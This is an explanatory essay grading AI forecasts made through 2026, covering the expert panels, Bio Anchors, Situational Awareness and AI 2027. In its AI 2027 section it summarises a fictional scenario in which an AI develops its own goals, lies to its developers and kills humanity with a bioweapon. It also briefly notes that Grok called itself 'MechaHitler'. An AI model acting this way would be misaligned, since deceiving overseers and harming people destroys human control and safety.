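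The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are a better test. The record was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the forecast period left.

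The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. Either they expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which fits their own shorter-range forecast better.

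In the summer of 2025, FRI also asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median answer among 277 experts was 60% by 2040. A quarter said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the listed problems, appeared in November 2026.

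| Forecast for 2040 | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 |

The median expert gets a respectable score, but these scores don't account for the date. If the experts had assumed a constant yearly chance of a first proof, their 60% would imply only about a 7% chance of one by November 2026. Most people expect AI to improve over time, so the experts' real figure for the first fifteen months was probably lower.

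All of these early results point towards underestimation, but the panel's questions for 2026 can resolve early only as a yes, so any overestimates won't show until the year ends. FRI doesn't seem to have published overall accuracy scores for the panel yet. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) tried to grade the forecasts from outside FRI and judged superforecasters and the public to be further behind events than AI experts were.

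The wording of a question can also decide its result. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension doesn't count, because both models had already been released.

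### A vote share reported as a probability

FRI misreported one of the panel's most quoted results. It originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer treatments. FRI had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard quoted the question in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025).

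A blogger who writes as titotal then worked through the difference. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and 10% would choose it anyway if it didn't. Her expected vote share is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

FRI scores by squared error, so 23% is her best answer. If it scored by absolute error, she should answer 10%, the share she considers most likely. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could also answer 23% if he expects the panel to disagree about it.

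FRI corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the 23% probably mixes forecasts of what panelists would choose with estimates of how likely the scenario is. The survey question ran to more than three pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to answering with the probability of the scenario itself.

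FRI used the odd wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and a vote gives it something definite to score. titotal suggested asking experts for both their own probability and a prediction about the panel. FRI replied that its main findings didn't depend on this question, which was one of 18, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report could stand.

FRI's later question about AGI also relies on a vote, but it asks for a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The experts' overall median would be in the late 2050s after including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100.

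### Biology: test scores and laboratory work

FRI found a clearer underestimate in a 2025 study of biological risk. It asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working out why laboratory experiments failed.

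Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. They associated the capability with a fivefold increase in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The forecasts were therefore about five years too late. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the full test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

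The risk estimates, like the tournament's forecasts of catastrophes, are much harder to check. It also isn't clear that experts would raise their estimates as they said they would. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a different group about a similar outbreak after o3 had passed the test, and the median estimate was again 0.3%.

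Parry and colleagues also describe a case where forecasters expected too much from AI. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use mid-2025 language models. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

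| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

About five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out that the models helped a little. But the median forecast implied about 20 successes among novices with language models.

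The virologists knew the most about the work but were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard these tasks are for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the difference between them and everyone else is not statistically significant, but the order of the groups is the reverse of that for AI questions in the 2022 tournament, where domain experts did better than superforecasters.

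Forecasters underestimated AI on a written test about laboratory work but overestimated it in Active Site's laboratory trial. Raising every forecast on the grounds that "experts underestimate AI" would have made the forecasts for that trial even less accurate.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were somewhat too high for most benchmarks and much too low for revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year.

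One forecast was for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median of 169 continued that trend for another year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The record had risen 20 points in about ten months, compared with 13 on the earlier trend.

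Her forecast of METR's time horizon looked too low even sooner. In January, the record at 50% success was just under five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but she forecast 24 because progress seemed to have sped up recently. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

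It may never be clear how accurate this forecast was. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also doubts that the measure works well for very long tasks, since a month of programming often consists of shorter pieces that several agents could do at once.

She also made predictions about ten specific tasks. She gave five about an 80% chance of being possible by the end of 2026 and five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) includes her own grades for these predictions from 13 August.

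| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
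| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her grades fit her probabilities quite well, though. She had expected AI to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and in August she judged that it had completed two or three of the easier ones and perhaps one of the harder ones. Her conclusion depends on how early in the year AI completed them, which her probabilities didn't specify. She also graded her own predictions, with a lot of help from two AI models.

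The prediction about a journal paper was the hardest to grade. By August, AI agents had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. Several people told Cotra that this wasn't enough, because an AI working alone still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and considered the prediction "beaten in spirit".

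## Two forecasts built on computing power: Bio Anchors and Situational Awareness

Cotra's best-known forecast looks decades ahead. Her *Draft report on AI timelines*, posted in September 2020 and usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when someone would be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Four years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner used a similar measure in his essay *Situational Awareness* to argue that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. It is too early to grade either date, but both writers published the numbers behind their forecasts, and many of those numbers can now be checked against what happened.

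### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra measured computation as the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10²³. She first asked how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she used the human brain as a guide and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several possible answers, which she called anchors. Epoch AI gives her median for each anchor and the weight she put on it.

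| Anchor | What it counts | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like model on tasks with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
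| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. For these, the calculation is roughly

operations needed = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons.

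A "second of experience" is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. Cotra based the first term on estimates of the brain's computing power. The last term, the number of lessons, grows with the size of the model. The middle term is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse, which might be about a second for predicting the next word and months for running a research project. Cotra considered this term the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

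She then estimated when a developer could afford such a training run. This happens when

spending × operations per dollar × improvement in algorithms

reaches the number of operations needed. She made a separate forecast for each term:

- **Spending:** the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles about every two years at first, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
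- **Price:** the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
- **Algorithms:** better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, again up to a limit.

The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded this to a median of 2050. She thought the model probably overstated the chance of an early arrival, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could delay it. But Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, suspected that the model was too conservative, partly because researchers might find something much more efficient than brute-force training.

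### The error in algorithmic progress

In February 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that he thought Cotra had been right about most of what her critics attacked, including her claim that progress would come from steadily increasing computation, but that her date now looked about twenty years too late. He compared her inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, using John Crox's report card on a later version of the model. Her estimates of spending and price were close, but she had forecast algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%.

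Algorithms that improve by 30% a year become 3.7 times as efficient in five years, while those that improve by 200% a year, tripling annually, become 243 times as efficient.

| | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Forecast over five years | Actual over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× | 3.7× | 243× |
| Physical computation | about 2.8× | 3.6× | about 160× | about 600× |
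| Both together ("effective computation") | 3.6× | 10.7× | about 600× | about 140,000× |

After five years, effective computation was therefore about 230 times what the forecast implied. Algorithms account for a factor of 65, and physical computation for most of the rest. The forecast underestimated physical computation partly because Cotra's model left out the growing length of training runs.

If transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective computation than was available in 2020, the wait in years is 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth). Growth of 3.6 times a year gives 21.6 years, or about 2042. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years, or 2033, and correcting everything gives 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because growth in her model slows as spending, prices and algorithms approach their limits.

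Those limits on algorithmic progress were also part of the error. For the short-horizon anchor, Cotra capped the improvement between 2020 and 2100 at a factor of about 100. By Epoch AI's figures, algorithms passed that limit in a little over four years. Correcting her growth rate but keeping her limits would give a later date than the simple calculation suggests.

Alexander also reports that Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into the later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. This overstates the effect of the new growth rates, because Crox also cut the computation required from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². The growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, while the lower computation requirement alone moved it from 2040 to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and 2030 is Crox's average across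 faster and slower scenarios.

Crox based the lower requirement on a guess that AI systems in 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admitted was hard to ground in data. So about half of the shift came from measured inputs, and the rest from one that nobody can measure directly yet. Nobody can directly measure Cotra's anchors yet either, and they span thirteen orders of magnitude. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible one would barely change her result. He can't tell whether that was good design or luck. The AI Futures Project bases the requirement in its own model on METR's time horizons instead of biological anchors.

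### Could she have known?

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate in her model, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks.

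Her adjustment made the forecast worse, but most of the error was already in the data. At 68% a year, algorithms would have improved 13-fold in five years, which is still 18 times too little. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already used the obvious improvements.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested, less charitably, that social pressure had perhaps largely fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had found a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom on this input because there was hardly any other research to use. The research she cited supports his reply. Even its fastest trend, a halving every 13 months, gives only a 25-fold improvement in five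 years, about a tenth of the actual improvement.

The reader answered that Cotra had found other ways to shorten her timeline. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040 for about five reasons, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs in her spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and getting a median of around 2030. This shows that people could use the same model and get dates twenty years apart, though it doesn't show that social pressure influenced Cotra.

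Some critics spotted the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, though he mentioned this almost in passing while criticizing her assumptions about hardware. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing two years after Cotra, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress than she had. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates.

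Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He argued that if existing techniques wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. Alexander thinks existing techniques worked sooner than Cotra expected, so Yudkowsky was right about the shorter timeline, but no new technique was needed. One critic of the retrospective disagrees, and counts letting models run longer before they answer as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander considers it too small to explain much of Cotra's error.

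### Superforecasters' estimates of the same inputs

In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast quantities similar to some of Cotra's inputs. The middle columns of this table come from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023).

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025 |
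| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5–2.3 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 0.6 years |

The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms, her worst input, and worse on the other two. But the questions weren't identical. The superforecasters predicted progress on image classification and the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

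The forecasters' inputs would have made Cotra's forecast much less accurate overall. They move the model's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090, mainly because the forecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. Even with their own inputs, the forecasters didn't accept the model's conclusions. The model then gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly, using a definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

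### How Situational Awareness counts progress

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, as reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, and OpenAI considered this a leak. He published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* that June and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

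In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that physical computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Together they increase effective computation tenfold each year. This is close to the 10.7-fold increase that Alexander later reported and nearly three times Cotra's yearly rate, though Aschenbrenner had four more years of data than Cotra.

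He also counts gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, developers can let a chatbot use tools, work through a problem in steps, or act as an agent. These gains are much harder to express as a multiple of computation.

Situational Awareness estimates that effective computation grew by roughly 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and compares the change in ability to that between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. It forecasts another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by 2027, and so another jump in ability of about the same size. That would bring models to the level of an AI researcher or engineer, which is how it defines AGI, and it calls this "strikingly plausible". The growth rates can be measured, but the step from computation to ability depends on an analogy with children, so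 the date could be wrong even if the growth rates are right.

His other predictions included:

- Models outperform college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026.
- The largest computing cluster grows from about 100,000 top-end chips in 2024 to a million in 2026.
- Yearly investment in AI rises from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026.
- AI revenue reaches a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026.
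- Open models fall behind, because American companies keep their best algorithms secret.
- The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### Three sets of grades

An audit in June 2025 checked the essay's numbers against public data. In March 2026 another grader used Anthropic's model Claude to assess the main claims and Google's Gemini to criticise the drafts. A scorecard published in June 2026 rated three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The three assessments are not independent, because the scorecard's maintainer also used Claude for much of the research and relied on the 2025 audit for the verdict on effective computation.

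The auditor drew straight lines between Aschenbrenner's figures for 2024 and 2026 to work out where things should have stood in mid-2025.

| Measure | Implied by the essay | Evidence in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | About 300,000 chips | 100,000–150,000 |
| Yearly investment | About $300 billion | About $320 billion at four companies, not all of it for AI |
| AI's share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3–2.9%, including supply under contract |
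| Yearly rate of AI revenue (early 2025) | $10 billion | $13 billion at Microsoft |

Total investment was on schedule, but the largest single cluster was two to three times smaller than forecast. The auditor attributed the shortfall to the difficulty of connecting, cooling and powering so many chips in one place.

The evidence on effective computation is less precise. The auditor estimated algorithmic progress at 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.6 to 6.3. That range rules out Cotra's factor of 1.3, but it fits forecasts much slower or faster than Aschenbrenner's. Part of the estimate came from papers announcing more efficient training methods, and a commenter warned that most such gains disappear when companies try the methods on large models.

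The physical computation used to train models also grew unevenly. Starting from GPT-4, the forecast trend reaches 10²⁶ operations in about July 2024. The first model to pass that level in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, seven months later in February 2025, and it used more than twice as much computation as the trend implied for that date. A grader could therefore have judged the forecast too fast in January 2025 and too slow in February.

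By June 2026 investment had exceeded the essay's forecast, and the scorecard's maintainer considered this Aschenbrenner's clearest success. Chip supply was still growing quickly that autumn. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Capability and revenue

The scorecard's maintainer judged the prediction about college graduates on track because GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The March evaluation also concluded that models had met the benchmarks, but that the change didn't feel like the leap Aschenbrenner had described. His comparison with a high-schooler doesn't define a test for such a leap.

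The prediction of AGI by 2027 was still open in June, when the maintainer thought nobody had shown an AI doing research from start to finish on its own. That objection is weaker now, because AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. The deadline is the end of 2027, and the remaining dispute will probably be about how much of an AI researcher's job a system has to do for the prediction to count as correct.

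Graders disagreed more sharply about revenue. The March evaluation called it Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, since he had predicted $100 billion by mid-2026 and the most generous figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that the prediction was off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go. The grader agreed that the mark seemed harsh and changed the wording.

The reader had a good point, because Aschenbrenner expected revenue to double every six months, and at that pace an industry on course for $100 billion in July would have about $63 billion in March. But his milestones don't match his growth rate. Doubling every six months from his starting figure of $2 billion in February 2024 gives only about $36 billion by March 2026, so by that measure $60 billion would have been well ahead of schedule.

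But the result depends on which companies' revenue is counted. In spring 2026 OpenAI was earning at a yearly rate of about $25 billion and Anthropic about $20 billion, so the $60 billion must include other companies. The auditor had looked for a single company to reach each milestone, and by that standard OpenAI was about eight months behind the path to $100 billion. Depending on how the evidence is read, Aschenbrenner can be ahead of schedule, almost exactly on it, or well behind.

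Revenue kept growing after the March evaluation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists "AI revenue explodes" first among the year's developments. In June, the scorecard's maintainer still described revenue as being well behind the prediction, but used spring figures, so neither evaluation tested the prediction at its mid-2026 deadline.

### Did open models fade?

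The scorecard marked only one prediction "wrong", the one about open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In January, Epoch AI (2026) described Chinese open models as closing in on American ones released only months before. By June, the scorecard's maintainer judged DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max to be three to six months behind the best closed models, at a fraction of the price.

A commenter thought "wrong" was too harsh, because open models were still far behind and investors clearly believed that closed ones had a lasting advantage. The maintainer agreed that the margin wasn't huge but kept the grade. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to guard its algorithms and trained models as state secrets, which would achieve much less if anyone could download something nearly as good a few months later. The maintainer said they would reconsider the grade if the gap exceeded about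 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

The best open models in December 2026 are Chinese and still some months behind the best closed ones, so open models haven't faded. Aschenbrenner was right on a narrower reading, that the very best models would stay closed. The gap is also larger than it appears, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Their advantage may come more from chips than from secret algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

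## AI 2027: its dated predictions against events

Ten months after *Situational Awareness*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far better than people at everything by the end of 2027. It attaches dates and numbers to many events, including benchmark scores and company valuations. Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded those numbers in February 2026 and estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In August, their group raised the estimate to 70–90%, partly because it had stopped counting some of the older predictions.

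### The scenario

Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean were the other two researchers on the project, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text for readability. The group first wrote the period from the present to mid-2025, then worked out what would happen next, period by period, until it reached an ending. It discarded the draft and started over several times. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and received comments from more than 100 readers.

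The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which leads the field:

- **Mid-2025:** Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them. Coding agents start to change how programmers work.
- **Late 2025:** OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research.
- **Early 2026:** Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by 50%.
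- **Mid-2026:** China begins to nationalise its AI research and sends most of its new AI chips to a single site.
- **Late 2026:** Junior programmers struggle to find work, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year.
- **January and February 2027:** Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps it secret, but China steals it.
- **March 2027:** Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", better than the best human programmers and much faster. Algorithms now improve four times as fast as they would without AI.
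- **Rest of 2027:** AI takes over the research itself. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the speedup passes 25x and 250x on the way to 2,000x for superintelligence.

By then the AI has goals of its own and lies to its developers. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, and a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up controlling an obedient superintelligence.

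In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published AI 2027, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, about three years after its date in the scenario.

Writing a scenario one likely step at a time also tends to make it too fast, as some forum readers pointed out. If five consecutive steps each have a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking ten, a writer who always picks the likelier duration gets a total of 20 months. The average total is 32 months, and the chance that every step takes four is only about 8%. Events would therefore run on average at about 0.6 times the speed of the story, even if the writer's probabilities were all right. This is a weaker excuse for the 2025 predictions, because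 they cover only the first few months.

### Calculating the pace multiplier

The group's grades use a pace multiplier:

pace = time the scenario allows for a change ÷ time the change really took.

A result of 1x means progress is on schedule, and 0.5x means it is half as fast as predicted. At 0.65x, the progress AI 2027 predicted for the 21 months from its publication to January 2027 would take about 32 months.

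OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, which gives a multiplier of 0.33x. Depending on the exact dates in June and October, the multiplier could be from 0.28x to 0.49x. In a comment on Second Thoughts, Lifland gives the spreadsheet's figure as 44%, which is consistent with a scenario date in late June and an actual date in early October.

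This multiplier depends heavily on the grading date, because a private company's valuation jumps when it raises money and stays the same in between. On 31 December 2025, almost nine months after publication, OpenAI was still valued at $500 billion, which would make the multiplier about 0.29x. A funding round in late February 2026 valued it at about $840 billion. The scenario's figure for April 2026 is $1 trillion, so the multiplier rose to about 0.9x, assuming steady growth between the scenario's dated valuations.

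### The February 2026 grades

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) used evidence up to the end of 2025.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | about 0.19x |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | Between the two | 1.04x or 0.66x |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | about 1.16x |
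| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44x |
| Uplift in AI software research | Higher than the group now believes | Similar to its original estimate for early 2025 | 0.17x |
| Computation | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace | close to 1x |

Two of the multipliers are derived. The SWE-bench multiplier is the actual gain of 2.5 points divided by the predicted gain of 13. The revenue multiplier follows from Lifland's remark that revenue and valuation averaged 80%.

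The result for SWE-bench depends on which scores count. Anthropic also reported about 80% for the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, using a method that runs several attempts in parallel and picks one. Using that score would raise the share of the predicted gain achieved from 19% to 62%, though a fair comparison would need a starting score measured the same way. OpenAI said in early 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a good test of the best models, because some of its tests were faulty and models had seen solutions in training.

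One of the scenario's predictions about computation may have been wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 took 10²⁷ operations to train, 50 times as many as GPT-4. The group's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but the group was very unsure because companies reveal so little about training.

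The group averaged within categories and then across them, which gave an overall figure of 58–66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group reasonably preferred the lower figures, even though they made its own forecast look worse, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computation and it thinks capabilities are a better guide to the pace of progress.

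### Two curves for the time horizon

The group published a graph of how METR's time horizon would grow if AI progressed as fast as in the scenario. The curve contained an error and did not match the forecasting model behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore graded progress against both the published curve and a typical run of the April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

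In the nine months to the end of 2025, the time horizon grew about as much as the model run implied for 9.4 months, or 1.04 times the predicted pace. The published curve implied the same growth in only 5.9 months, so measured against that curve, the pace was 0.66 times the prediction. The 1.04 figure is a fairer test of the model, but a track record should normally use the 0.66 figure because it tests the forecast that was published. The group reports both, and adds that its newer model would have given a result somewhere in between.

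The next grading could have a similar problem. For the end of 2026, the old model implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. A run of the newer model, adjusted by hand to match the scenario's speed, implies about a year of work, or roughly 2,000 hours, which is about 17 times as long. A reader reasonably asked which of these was the prediction.

### Slow progress or a wrong starting point?

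Uplift, the degree to which AI speeds up AI research, matters most to the scenario because the rapid events of 2027 depend on it. It also had the lowest multiplier, 17%. Second Thoughts interpreted this to mean that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, but Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the main problem was their starting estimate.

AI 2027 was written before METR published its trial of experienced programmers, who took longer on tasks when they could use AI. The forecasters later concluded that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had estimated uplift at 1.2x in April 2025 and predicted 1.5x by the end of the year, but the true figures were 1.0x and 1.25x. Uplift would have risen by only 0.05 from their original estimate instead of 0.3, which is 0.17 times the predicted pace. It would have risen by 0.25 from the true starting point,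 or 0.83 times the predicted pace.

Kokotajlo thinks the grade is "arguably" too harsh for this reason. If the trend is right but starts too low, the scenario's events would arrive late by a roughly fixed amount, whereas a true pace of 0.17x would make them later and later. But the low starting point is still a forecasting error, and uplift remains uncertain. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median speedup of 2x on coding, but the METR trial is a good reason to distrust such reports, since its participants wrongly believed AI had helped them. When the group graded the scenario again in August 2026, it still found uplift well behind schedule.

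### Grading the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Agents that could book a trip appeared in 2025 but struggled to find users, as predicted, while coding agents spread quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that some predictions were easy. For example, the description of how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when the scenario was published.

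They also recorded some misses. In the scenario, the leading American companies were three to nine months apart, but the actual gap was at most about two months. The scenario also had AI models in public use no longer causing incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The group called this a "potential counterexample" because the prediction covered only unprompted behaviour, and users had prompted some but not all of what Grok said.

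Readers thought some of the grades were too generous. The group had counted dangerous biological knowledge as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. One reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the higher level, and that there was much less evidence that models help with laboratory work. Another pointed out that companies were releasing their best models within a month or so, while OpenBrain, the company in the scenario, keeps its models to itself for longer. Kokotajlo agreed in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post and said he had forgotten to mention it.

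Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to only about 40 organisations. A grader would therefore have marked that prediction wrong in February but at least partly right in April.

### The August regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace of actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecasts. The group called the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", "very on-point", but thought the next section was less accurate.

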